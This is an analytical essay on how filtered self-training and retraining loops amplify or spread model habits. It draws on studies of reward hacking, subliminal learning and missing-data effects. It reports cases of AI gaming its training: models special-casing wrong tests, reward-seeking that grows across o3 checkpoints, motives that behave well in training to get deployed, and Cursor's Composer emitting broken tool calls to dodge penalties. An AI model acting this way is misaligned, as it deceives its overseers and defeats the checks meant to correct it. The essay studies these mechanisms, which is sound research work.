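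Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They proved that if all learners share a prior (their initial beliefs about which rules are plausible) and each passes on data from the rule it now finds most probable, the chain eventually concentrates on a single rule. That rule is a peak of the prior, at least among the rules a filter allows.

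Their main experiments didn't change any weights. Instead, each generation got its predecessor's examples in the prompt. In one experiment, the models invented acronyms with matching word lists, and an acronym counted as easy if it was a common English word. A chain that began with 4 easy acronyms out of 20 ended with 93.5% easy ones, without any selection for them. When the researchers passed on only hard acronyms, the chain ended at 25.0%. The results varied a lot between runs, but the model kept producing easy acronyms even when its examples contained none.

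In a second experiment, models had to work out which objects switch on a light. One object was a screen, and a stray sentence in the prompt about turning off the screen made "screen: off" a more likely guess. Without a check, an older version of GPT-3.5 ended with rules that fit 4.8 of the 8 original examples on average, and 70% of the rules had the screen off. With an external program checking the rules, they fit 7.7 examples on average, and 80% had the screen off. The check removed wrong rules but not the bias, because a rule with the screen off could fit every example.

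Ren and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on its own ranked responses, and the responses grew longer during training. This is weaker evidence of training bias because the judge that ranked the responses may have favored longer ones. Instructing the judge to prefer concise answers limited the growth. Ren and colleagues suggest a suitable filter for harmful biases. When responses are losing variety, they suggest running fewer generations or adding examples of the pattern that is becoming rarer.

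*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote 50,000 text continuations per generation for ten generations, and each new generation was the original base model fine-tuned on the previous generation's text. The study compared three filters, which kept all the text, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model scored highest for answerable questions, consistency and ease of summarizing. Each condition used five random seeds.

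English irregular verb forms declined by 3.1% after one unfiltered generation, 21.6% after five and 42.7% after ten. Rare forms disappeared first. "Wrung" had given way to "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived. With the quality filter, the decline after ten generations was 15.3%. The random filter, for which S is zero on average, had little effect when it was compared on a measure of how systematically sentence structure follows meaning. Scores on that measure began at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 without a filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter.

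Some of this decline probably arose before any learning took place. The sampling settings made likely words even likelier and cut off the least likely ones, so rare forms appeared in the generated text less often than the models' own probabilities implied. In the rule, this loss is also part of b, and a developer could reduce it by changing those settings.

Restarting from the base model did not protect the irregular verbs, because the text carried the losses forward. This result and Ren's theorem that biases grow both seem to conflict with Roe's results, probably because the studies looked at different biases. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the initial model mostly lacked, and a restarted model drifts back toward its own tendencies. Those tendencies already include a preference for regular verbs and common words. In both cases the chain moves toward what the base model favors,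 so restarting protects better against acquired habits than against native ones.

### A habit that rose after the filter had removed it

Training bias can outweigh a filter that removes every visible instance of a behavior. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. Code could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. They used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) to instruct the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, and it hacked in 28% of its attempts.

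They then sampled ten attempts per problem and kept one without a hack. A judge model screened the results, and the researchers found two or three hacks by hand that it had missed. This left 146 clean examples. Before training, they deleted the system prompt, so the examples looked like answers to a neutral request.

The retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on clean examples with the system prompt left in reduced hacking, as one would expect. Training on clean examples without the prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt left in.

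The accepted data contained no hacking, so the retrained model's entire hacking rate belongs to the transmission term. Some remaining hacking would be unsurprising, because 146 examples can't be expected to eliminate the behavior. For the rate to rise above its original level, though, training must add a positive bias larger than h times the share the filter removed. Here that bias came from changing the prompt between generation and training, which ordinary filtered self-training need not do.

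The researchers attribute this to the reasoning, which was not clean even though the answers were. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Fine-tuning made this kind of reasoning more common under a neutral prompt, and the reasoning sometimes ended in a hack.

Readers of the post proposed other explanations. One suggested that the filter had changed the mix of problems. It would remove problems that invite hacking, and on the rest, talking about the tests is about the most hack-like thing a model can do. The researchers replied that they had sampled ten attempts per problem, which kept many of those problems in. This weakens the objection, though the filter still removed problems on which all ten attempts were hacks. Another reader suspected that the judge had missed some hacks. The manual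 search counts against this, as does an earlier multiple-choice version, which gave the same result without a judge.

A third reader recognized the experiment as prompt distillation, a known technique in which a developer trains a model on outputs produced under a special prompt so that it behaves as if the prompt were always there. The researchers agreed that the experiment was a variant of it. Surprisingly, the effect survived the removal of the behavior the prompt had asked for. This account is compatible with the one about reasoning, since the reasoning could have carried the prompt's influence. Training on the answers alone would test that, and the researchers agreed it would be informative but had not done it.

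The effect also depends on how much a model hacks before training. The same examples raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. But every model hacked more after training with the prompt deleted than with it kept. ariana_azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and its multiple-choice variant, and think the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

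### Traits that the traces do not show

The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the examples. The researchers thought the extra strength might come from *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it. In the best-known experiments, by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a "teacher" model that prefers some animal writes sequences of numbers, a filter discards anything that isn't a number, and a "student" model trained on the numbers comes to prefer the same animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the result but finds that its size depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that some models don't show it.

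A selection differential computed from the traces can't register a trait that no trace displays, so its effect on the next model ends up in b. Filtered self-training is also close to the most favorable setting for such transfer, because teacher and student are versions of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this matters, using two families of small models called Pythia and OLMo. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

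| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

How often the teacher used each number was enough to preserve some of the transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

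Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. In those experiments, the effect peaked at intermediate matrix sizes and vanished when all the weights were trained. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so the effect doesn't always depend on LoRA. But that model is much smaller than the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models in Nief's main experiments, and there is still little evidence about whether the effect occurs when developers retrain all the weights of a large model.

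Nief and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the system prompt. One student chose the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% of the time under an empty one. The untrained model chose it 8.9% of the time.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen et al., 2026) followed such a trait for ten generations. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each write number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those numbers. They then repeated the process with each new model. The first models mentioned owls in every answer about animals, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts. After the first drop, each generation kept on average 86% of its predecessor's rate at first and 93% later. This resembles the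 restart formula with p₀ at zero, where a share shrinks by a constant factor each round, except that the decay slowed. The three lines may overstate the effect, because the researchers chose two of them for how many of their outputs passed the numbers-only filter. In another line, the first model wrote mostly words, few outputs passed, and the trait did not carry over.

Testing a student only for the teacher's original trait can miss some of what it inherits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related traits too. The test prompt can also hide a trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls altogether, but their internal activity still showed the shift that the owl training had produced. A developer who measures a habit's share under a different prompt from the one used in deployment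 could therefore record zero for a habit that users still see.

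## When task mix or a companion behavior does the work

A behavior can have a large selection differential without affecting acceptance at all. Suppose the coding assistant sometimes ends its reply with a cheerful sign-off, and users don't care either way. Half of its tasks are easy, and users accept 90% of the traces on those. The other half are hard, and users accept 30%. The sign-off appears in 80% of easy traces and 20% of hard ones, perhaps because it suits work that went smoothly. In 1,000 traces, the counts are:

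| Tasks | Traces | With sign-off | Accepted | Accepted with sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 400 | 450 | 360 |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 150 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 390 |

The sign-off's share rises from 50% to 65%, so S is 15 points, about twice the S of test-running in the earlier example. Users accept 90% of easy traces and 30% of hard ones whether or not the sign-off is there. Its share rose because the filter raised the share of easy traces from 50% to 75%, and the sign-off is more common on easy traces. A developer who compares only overall acceptance rates will find 78% for traces with the sign-off and 42% for traces without it, and may well conclude, wrongly, that users love it.

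### Selection within tasks and between tasks

Let rₖ be the fraction of all traces that come from tasks of type k, pₖ the behavior's share in those traces, and āₖ their average acceptance rate. Among accepted traces, type k makes up a fraction rₖ′ = rₖāₖ/ā, and the behavior has share pₖ′ within it. The selection differential is then

S = Σ rₖ′pₖ′ − Σ rₖpₖ

Adding and subtracting Σ rₖ′pₖ gives

S = Σ rₖ′(pₖ′ − pₖ) + Σ (rₖ′ − rₖ)pₖ

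The sum with pₖ′ − pₖ is the within-task part. It compares traces on the same type of task, and it is zero if the behavior makes no difference to acceptance on any type. The sum with rₖ′ − rₖ is the between-task part, which comes from the change in the task mix. For the sign-off, the within-task part is zero and the between-task part is 0.25 × 0.80 − 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.15, which is all of S.

In the Price equation, Cov(w, z) equals the average covariance within task types plus the covariance across types between average w and average z. Biologists use the same split to separate selection within groups of animals from selection between groups.

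The within-task and between-task parts of S can have opposite signs. If users find the sign-off mildly irritating, they might accept 88% of easy-task traces with it and 98% without, and 22% of hard-task traces with it and 32% without. The average acceptance rates are still 90% for easy tasks and 30% for hard ones. Of the 600 accepted traces, 374 contain the sign-off, so S is 12.3 points, the sum of −2.7 within tasks and +15 between them. The sign-off looks popular overall even though users dislike it on both types of task, an example of Simpson's paradox.

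The accuracy of the split depends on how the task types are defined. If "easy" covers both fixing a typo and renaming a function across ten files, some of the difference between those jobs is counted in the within-task part. The cleanest comparison uses many attempts at the same task, which are possible in a benchmark but rare in real use.

### What the next model learns from a changed mix

With the users who don't care about the sign-off, it still appears in 80% of accepted easy traces and 20% of accepted hard ones. A model that learns the right share for each task type therefore behaves as its predecessor did. Users keep bringing easy and hard tasks in equal numbers, so the sign-off's share stays at 50%, and none of the 15 points of S carries over to the new model. With the irritated users, the same kind of learner would sign off less on both task types, and the share would fall to 46.4%,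 even though S was positive.

By contrast, a model that learned only one overall rate would sign off in 65% of its traces whatever the task, and the full 15 points would carry over.

Real models probably fall in between. If training moves each type's share a fifth of the way toward the overall 65%, the sign-off falls from 80% to 77% on easy tasks and rises from 20% to 29% on hard ones, for a total share of 53%. Retention, the fraction of S that appears in the new model, is then one fifth, even if training absorbs users' preferences within each task perfectly. A developer who used the sign-off's retention to forecast test-running would underestimate how fast test-running spreads.

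### Limits on traces per task

Keeping the same number of accepted traces for every task makes rₖ′ equal to rₖ, which removes the between-task part. In the example, a developer could keep all 150 accepted hard traces and a random 150 of the 450 easy ones. Of those 300 traces, 30 + 120 = 150 contain the sign-off, which returns its share to 50%. The easy traces have to be chosen at random, because a rule such as "keep the shortest" is another filter.

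Acceptance rates vary widely between tasks. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter math model almost always solved about 40% of the problems in one dataset and almost never solved about 18%.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) limited how many correct solutions each problem could add to the training set in ReST-EM, Google DeepMind's version of filtered self-training. They sampled 32 solutions to each math problem and 64 to each programming problem, and kept at most 10 correct ones per problem. They wanted to keep the training set varied and avoid overfitting to easy problems, which would otherwise supply far more of the correct solutions.

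However, some problems will not reach the limit of 10 kept solutions. With 32 samples per problem, a problem solved 90% of the time nearly always reaches it, while one solved 30% of the time averages about 8.8. For the sign-off, this limit would cut S from 15 points to about 2. But a problem solved 5% of the time yields only 1.6 correct solutions on average, and one that is never solved yields none. Even the Blocksworld limit of one trace per task left out every task without a valid plan. Weighting each trace in inverse proportion to its task's acceptance rate would even out the solved tasks, but a single lucky trace could then count for a lot.

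Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems and trained on all the correct ones after removing duplicates. Of the 100 problems, 34 were hard, and they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers. A habit that appeared in every answer to a hard problem and nowhere else would have fallen from 34% of the sampled answers to 7.5% of the kept ones, however useful it was.

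Other methods push the mix toward hard tasks. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes giving every problem 2 attempts, then 10 more to those still unsolved, then 100 more to those unsolved after that. This can overshoot, so that hard problems supply more answers than easy ones. If the developer keeps every correct answer, a problem solved 5% of the time supplies about 3.3 on average, and one solved 90% of the time only 1.9. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) goes further by discarding the easier cluster of problems in each source and then drawing more examples from the harder sources. If the assistant's developer threw out all the easy traces, the sign-off's S would go from +15 points to −30, still without users' opinion of it playing any part.

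Some reinforcement learning avoids the problem differently. Chaudhry compares filtered training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and scores each against the average for that problem. An accepted answer to an easy problem gets little credit because most of the others passed too. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the group has no effect on training. A habit therefore gains nothing from being common on easy problems. It can still gain from appearing in the better answers to the same problem, which limits on traces per task don't prevent either.

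### Companion behaviors

Suppose that when the assistant runs the tests, it also tends to put a checklist in its reply. The checklist appears in 70% of traces with a test run and 20% of the others, and users pay no attention to it. Filtering raises the share of test-running from 20% to 27.3%, as before. The checklist was in 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 30% of all traces, and it is in 33.6% of the accepted ones. In general, if c₁ is the companion's share in traces with the favored behavior and c₀ its share in the rest,

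S of the companion = (c₁ − c₀) × S of the favored behavior

Here that is 0.5 × 7.3, or about 3.6 points. The formula holds as long as the companion behavior doesn't affect acceptance once the favored behavior is accounted for. Biologists call the genetic version hitchhiking.

The arithmetic is the same as for task mix, with traces grouped by whether they contain a test run instead of by difficulty. The outcome can differ because users choose the tasks, while whether the tests are run depends on the model. A model that learns every share correctly will not get easier tasks, so the sign-off will be as frequent as before. But the same model will run the tests more often, so the checklist will also become more frequent, even if the model doesn't confuse one task with another.

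OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit grew in later models. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response roughly 80 times that elsewhere. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for its playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without either word.

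OpenAI compared outputs for the same problem, so task mix can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward model scored outputs higher for the word itself or for the playful writing around it. OpenAI describes both possibilities, reporting that creature metaphors got especially high rewards and that the word was a tic in examples rewarded for their style.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI applied the reward only under that prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Some of the model's own outputs then went into later fine-tuning data, where OpenAI found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause and began filtering creature words out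 of its training data.

### Motives as companions

The motive behind a test run can spread in the same way as a checklist, though unlike the checklist it may not be visible in the trace. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a *behavioral selection model* of this process. The model tracks cognitive patterns, which are things inside the AI that drive its actions, such as motives. A pattern gains influence over the deployed model to the extent that the actions it causes during training lead to the pattern being selected.

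AIs with quite different motivations can have high acceptance rates. One might want reward for its own sake. Another might want power in the long run and behave well in training so that its developer deploys it. A third might have several narrow drives, such as pleasing the user and getting tests to pass. If one way of behaving is best in training, all three will behave that way. The filter can't select between them because their acceptance rates are then equal, but they may act very differently after deployment.

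One of the two has since stressed that the model leaves out some influences on an AI's motives. An AI might reflect on its motives and change them, and this could be the main influence on what it wants. Once AI systems have better memory and communicate more, motives might also spread between them during deployment, much as culture spreads among people. The model also leaves out many of the concrete ways a motive can arise.

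When selection favors neither of two patterns, how common each one is at the start matters more. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* compares two motives that succeed equally often in training, only one of which leads to good behavior outside training. Simulations that differ only in the motives' starting frequencies produce identical training results, but the model generalizes well only in the run where the good motive started out more common.

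The toy model also has a rich-get-richer effect that filtering alone would not produce. Under the replicator equation, two patterns with equal fitness keep the same ratio to each other. In Geodesic's model, the replicator rate x(f − f̄) applies to the parameter that controls a pattern's probability instead of to the share x. The parameter for a common successful pattern therefore increases faster than the parameter for a rare one that earns the same reward. If two successful patterns start at 30% and 10% and a failing one starts at 60%, with rewards of 1 and 0, the ratio between the successful patterns rises from 3 to about 24 by the time the failing one falls to 1%. Fine-tuning that exactly reproduced the shares among accepted traces would leave the ratio at 3. The extra growth is part of transmission, so a developer who looked only at S would miss it.

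### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which a companion behavior is easy to track. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice science questions, using the same questions under both labels, and wrote answers for two characters. Alice gives her name, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Bob gives his name and does the reverse.

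They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 such answers, split equally between the characters. The resulting model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. Next came reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the name did not count. Over five random seeds, the results were on average:

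| | Before | After training on A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering as Alice | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |

The model had not forgotten any science, since its accuracy under label A ended close to the original Gemma's 65.1% and label B used the same questions. Only Alice earned reward under label A, so she made up half of the traces and essentially all of the rewarded ones. Selecting her also selected her refusals under label B. No training trace contained such a refusal, so the change could not have shown up in S, as with subliminal traits. Training on label B instead selected Bob and drove accuracy under label A to zero.

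If Alice's probability doubles, accuracy under label A should roughly double too, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the gap to their measuring accuracy always on the model's most probable output, which exaggerates small initial imbalances between Alice and Bob. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

A version that labels questions by year is closer to a retraining loop. Three characters answered questions labeled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused anything later. The 2024 character started with 78% of the probability. After training on questions labeled 2025, the 2025 character had 81%, and after further training on 2026, the 2026 character had 96%. Each update fixed the failure on questions from the year it trained on, but accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who kept retraining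 on recent work would see steady improvement and still see the same failure the following year.

The researchers put these characters into the model on purpose, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is common. The pattern held in three other models, including Gemma 3 27B, and with two different question sets in place of the labels. It was less clean when the characters differed in reasoning language (English or Chinese) instead of name. Barzdukas and colleagues found it hard to combine these more realistic features in one experiment. They regard their mechanism as a special case of Mallen and Shlegeris's model.

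### Which habits carry over to other tasks

Even without a planted behavior, ordinary models have several ways of solving a problem, and training on one kind of task changes which they use on others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics and compared its reasoning before and after on 240 questions from six benchmarks. With 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Math scores rose, but results on other subjects varied. A Gemma model trained on the same problems often changed in the opposite direction from Qwen.

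Their theorem gives one possible reason. In a simplified model, each training task raises the probability of every strategy that works on it, and those changes carry over to a new task in proportion to its similarity to the training tasks. If training continues long enough, only the strategies with the most total support survive on the new task. Suppose strategy X works on all three training tasks, strategy Y works on only two, and the new task is equally similar to all three. X then displaces Y on the new task, even if only Y works there. The proof assumes that the model's internal description of each task stays fixed during training, which real training doesn't guarantee.

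*Physics of RL*, a blog post by a co-author of a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, applies similar reasoning to one worrying habit. *Reward-seeking* here means reasoning about how a grader will score the work and then acting on that. In each training environment, the model earns

expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, s is the average reward of those attempts, and l is the average reward of the rest, which rely on "local" skills suited to that environment. Reward-seeking grows wherever s is greater than l. Both s and l improve with practice, faster for whichever approach the model uses more, and practice in one environment can also help in others.

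Rough arithmetic shows why the number of environments matters. Suppose reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts and practice at it in one environment counts half as much in every other, while local skills don't transfer at all. With 20 environments, reward-seeking gets 0.01 × (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 0.1 units of practice per environment, and local skill gets 0.99. With 200 environments, the two are about equal. If reward-seeking starts at 0.1%, it needs about 2,000 environments to match local skill. In the post's simulations, which follow the whole course of training, a rarer habit also needs more environments before it takes over. The relationship is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

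The post therefore proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, provided that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. This hypothesis is untested, as the post outlines experiments with small models but reports none. It also calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at it. One commenter objected that reward-seeking should have a downside, since a model that still needs the local skill may gain little by also thinking about the grader. The comments also note that arithmetic transfers well, so the argument favors general skills of every kind, including the ones developers want.

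Some evidence suggests that the habit itself can grow during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied several saved versions (checkpoints) from one training run of OpenAI's o3. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders preferred a certain coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. The gap between the two copies showed how far the model sided with the grader, and it tended to widen from the early checkpoints to the late ones. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), they caution that this trend comes from a single run of one model family. Comparing checkpoints from the same run also can't separate the effect of varied tasks from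 that of more training.

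## What happens when abandoned or broken sessions are not logged

A user who closes the editor while the coding assistant is still running tests has neither accepted nor rejected the work. If the software records only finished sessions, the trace never reaches the filter. Such losses can change a behavior's share just as the filter does, and they are harder to notice because the developer has no trace to look at.

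### Logging rate times acceptance

A behavior's *logging rate*, ℓ, is the fraction of its traces that the developer records and passes to the filter. If the model produces N traces with the behavior, ℓN of them reach the filter. If the filter accepts a fraction g of those, ℓ·g·N traces enter training. The acceptance rate that counts for selection is therefore

a = ℓ·g

Filtering multiplies a behavior's odds by a₁/a₀, its acceptance rate divided by that of the other traces, and this ratio now has two factors:

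a₁/a₀ = (ℓ₁/ℓ₀) × (g₁/g₀)

Suppose again that the assistant runs the tests in 20% of traces, and that the filter accepts 60% of logged traces with a test run and 40% of the others. Test runs are slow, so some users leave before they finish. If the developer logs 70% of traces with a test run and 95% of the others, the acceptance rates among all traces, logged or not, are 42% and 38%. The odds of a test run then rise by a factor of 1.1, instead of 1.5 with complete logging, and traces with a test run make up 21.6% of the accepted traces instead of 27.3%. If the developer logged less than about 63% of traces with a test run, their share would shrink, even though users who stay to the end prefer them.

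Test-running appears in only 15.6% of the logged traces, so a developer who compared these with the accepted traces would find a rise of 6.1 points. The rise from all the model's traces, logged and unlogged, is 1.6 points.

### Why sessions go missing

Some sessions are lost for reasons unrelated to the model's behavior. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of coding models, describes an audit in which roughly 16% of early training traces contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated computer where the model works. Nearly full disks caused timeouts that spoiled 6% to 7% of all attempts. If such faults affect every kind of trace equally often, ℓ₁/ℓ₀ is 1 and they don't change S on average.

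Abandoned or broken sessions can still slow learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that injected random tool failures into the training of a small model. Failure rates of up to 5% of tool calls made little difference to how well the model did in a failure-free test, but at 10% training became slower and less stable.

Other losses depend on what the model did. Slow behaviors will run into more timeouts, and behaviors that produce complicated commands will produce more malformed ones. Anthropic's consumer policy excludes deleted conversations, so users who delete a conversation because the answer was bad remove a failure from the data. GitHub's policy excludes business customers, whose projects may call for different habits.

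Statisticians classify missing data by what the loss depends on, using terms that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Data are *missing completely at random* if every record has the same chance of being lost. They are *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things the developer has recorded, such as the user's subscription plan. They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among records that match on everything the developer has recorded. When a user leaves because the assistant is getting nowhere and the session isn't logged, the data are missing not at random, because the failure caused the loss.

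Leaving is an ambiguous signal. Web search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for when someone reads the answer on the results page and leaves without clicking. A programmer may likewise copy three lines from the assistant's reply and close the window satisfied.

### The same sessions in four pipelines

Take 100 sessions in which the assistant runs the full test suite before replying (behavior A) and 100 in which it replies at once (behavior B):

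| | Accepted | Rejected | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 |

Assume for now that every abandoned session was a failure. Then A succeeds in 50% of sessions and B in 60%. But if the developer doesn't log abandoned sessions, the logged acceptance rate is 83% for A and 67% for B.

Whether this misleading comparison affects the next model depends on how the developer builds the training set. The table gives A's share of the training data, which would be 50% without any selection:

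| Training data | Abandoned sessions dropped | Abandoned sessions logged |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptances only | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Everything the user did not reject | 45.5% | 56.3% |
| Explicit acceptances from equal numbers of logged A and B sessions | 55.6% | 45.5% |

In the first pipeline, the training set contains 50 traces of A and 60 of B whether or not the other sessions are logged. The logging rates of 60% and 90% exactly offset the misleading acceptance rates.

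The second pipeline counts a session as accepted when the user gives no feedback. A then gets 90 traces and B gets 70, so A gains from sessions it failed. Dropping abandoned sessions removes the error in this pipeline.

In the third pipeline, the developer draws 60 logged sessions of each kind to balance the comparison. These include 50 acceptances for A and 40 for B. Retrying can have the same effect if the software repeats a broken step until it works, because the session keeps its behavior and eventually enters the log. If the software restarts the whole session instead, the model chooses between A and B again, and the logged sessions keep their ratio of 60 to 90.

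The fourth pipeline uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. If abandoned sessions are dropped, A averages 0.67 and B averages 0.33, so training makes A more common. If they are counted as −1, A averages 0 and B averages 0.20, so A becomes rarer. If they are logged with a reward of 0, A still leads by 0.40 to 0.30, and it falls behind only when the penalty for abandonment is more than a third of a point.

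Dropping a trace has the same effect as rejecting it only if rejection carries no negative weight and the developer doesn't replace the dropped traces with new ones. Rejection can carry negative weight even when no reward is below 0. GRPO scores each answer against the average for its group, so a reward of 0 becomes a negative score whenever another answer in the group earned 1. A developer who uses only rewards of 0 and 1 can therefore still favor A by dropping its failures.

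### Broken tool calls at Cursor

Cursor encountered this problem in live use. In March 2026, the company described how it trains Composer on its users' responses. Jackson and colleagues explain that in each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from sessions with the current model and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version on suites including its own CursorBench, and deploys that version if the tests show no significant regression.

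The company reports the results of A/B tests, which compare versions on different groups of users, for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures about its own product, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first figure may also reflect a selection effect. If it is a rate per edit, it would rise when the model avoids risky edits, even if the edits it still makes are no better.

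When training Composer, Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid *tool calls*, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. Training can produce this behavior without any intention on the model's part, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. Attempts with valid calls then average −0.6, so training makes them less probable. Since the probabilities of everything the model might do add up to 1, something else has to become more probable. Broken calls can therefore increase even if none ever earns a reward.

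Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average attempt. The original rule would not have caused this harm in filtered self-training. A session that ends in a broken call produces no accepted trace, so the filter selects against broken calls whether or not the developer logs them.

Better logging would not have solved Cursor's second case, though it looks similar. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged unnecessary ones. Jackson and colleagues report that the editing rate falls steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed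 the reward function to stabilize the behavior, but its account does not give the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulated training, because real users notice when the work isn't done. That is plausible for traces that reach the reward calculation, but a user could have been annoyed by one of the broken calls without any effect on training.

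Longer tasks may leave more sessions without a logged outcome. Most Composer sessions are short, and feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future users to leave an agent working and return only every few hours. If a developer closes the log on a fixed schedule, more slow sessions will still be waiting for an outcome, which selects against whatever model behavior makes sessions slow.

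Cursor has since corrected bad tool calls more directly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated sessions with penalties for poor calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) describes a more targeted method. When Composer 2.5 calls an unavailable tool, Cursor inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model toward what it would have done with the reminder. This corrects the faulty step without discarding or penalizing the rest of the session.

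### Answers that run out of room

Most of the evidence on dropping versus penalizing comes from the related problem of model answers that reach a length limit and break off without a result. Developers can score such an answer as a failure or *mask* it, which keeps it from influencing the weights.

*DAPO* (2025) argues for masking because a penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking made training more stable and improved the results. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off some 40% of answers at the start of training. When these scored zero, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy among the finished answers fell sharply during the first 100 steps, so much of the early improvement probably came from finishing more often.

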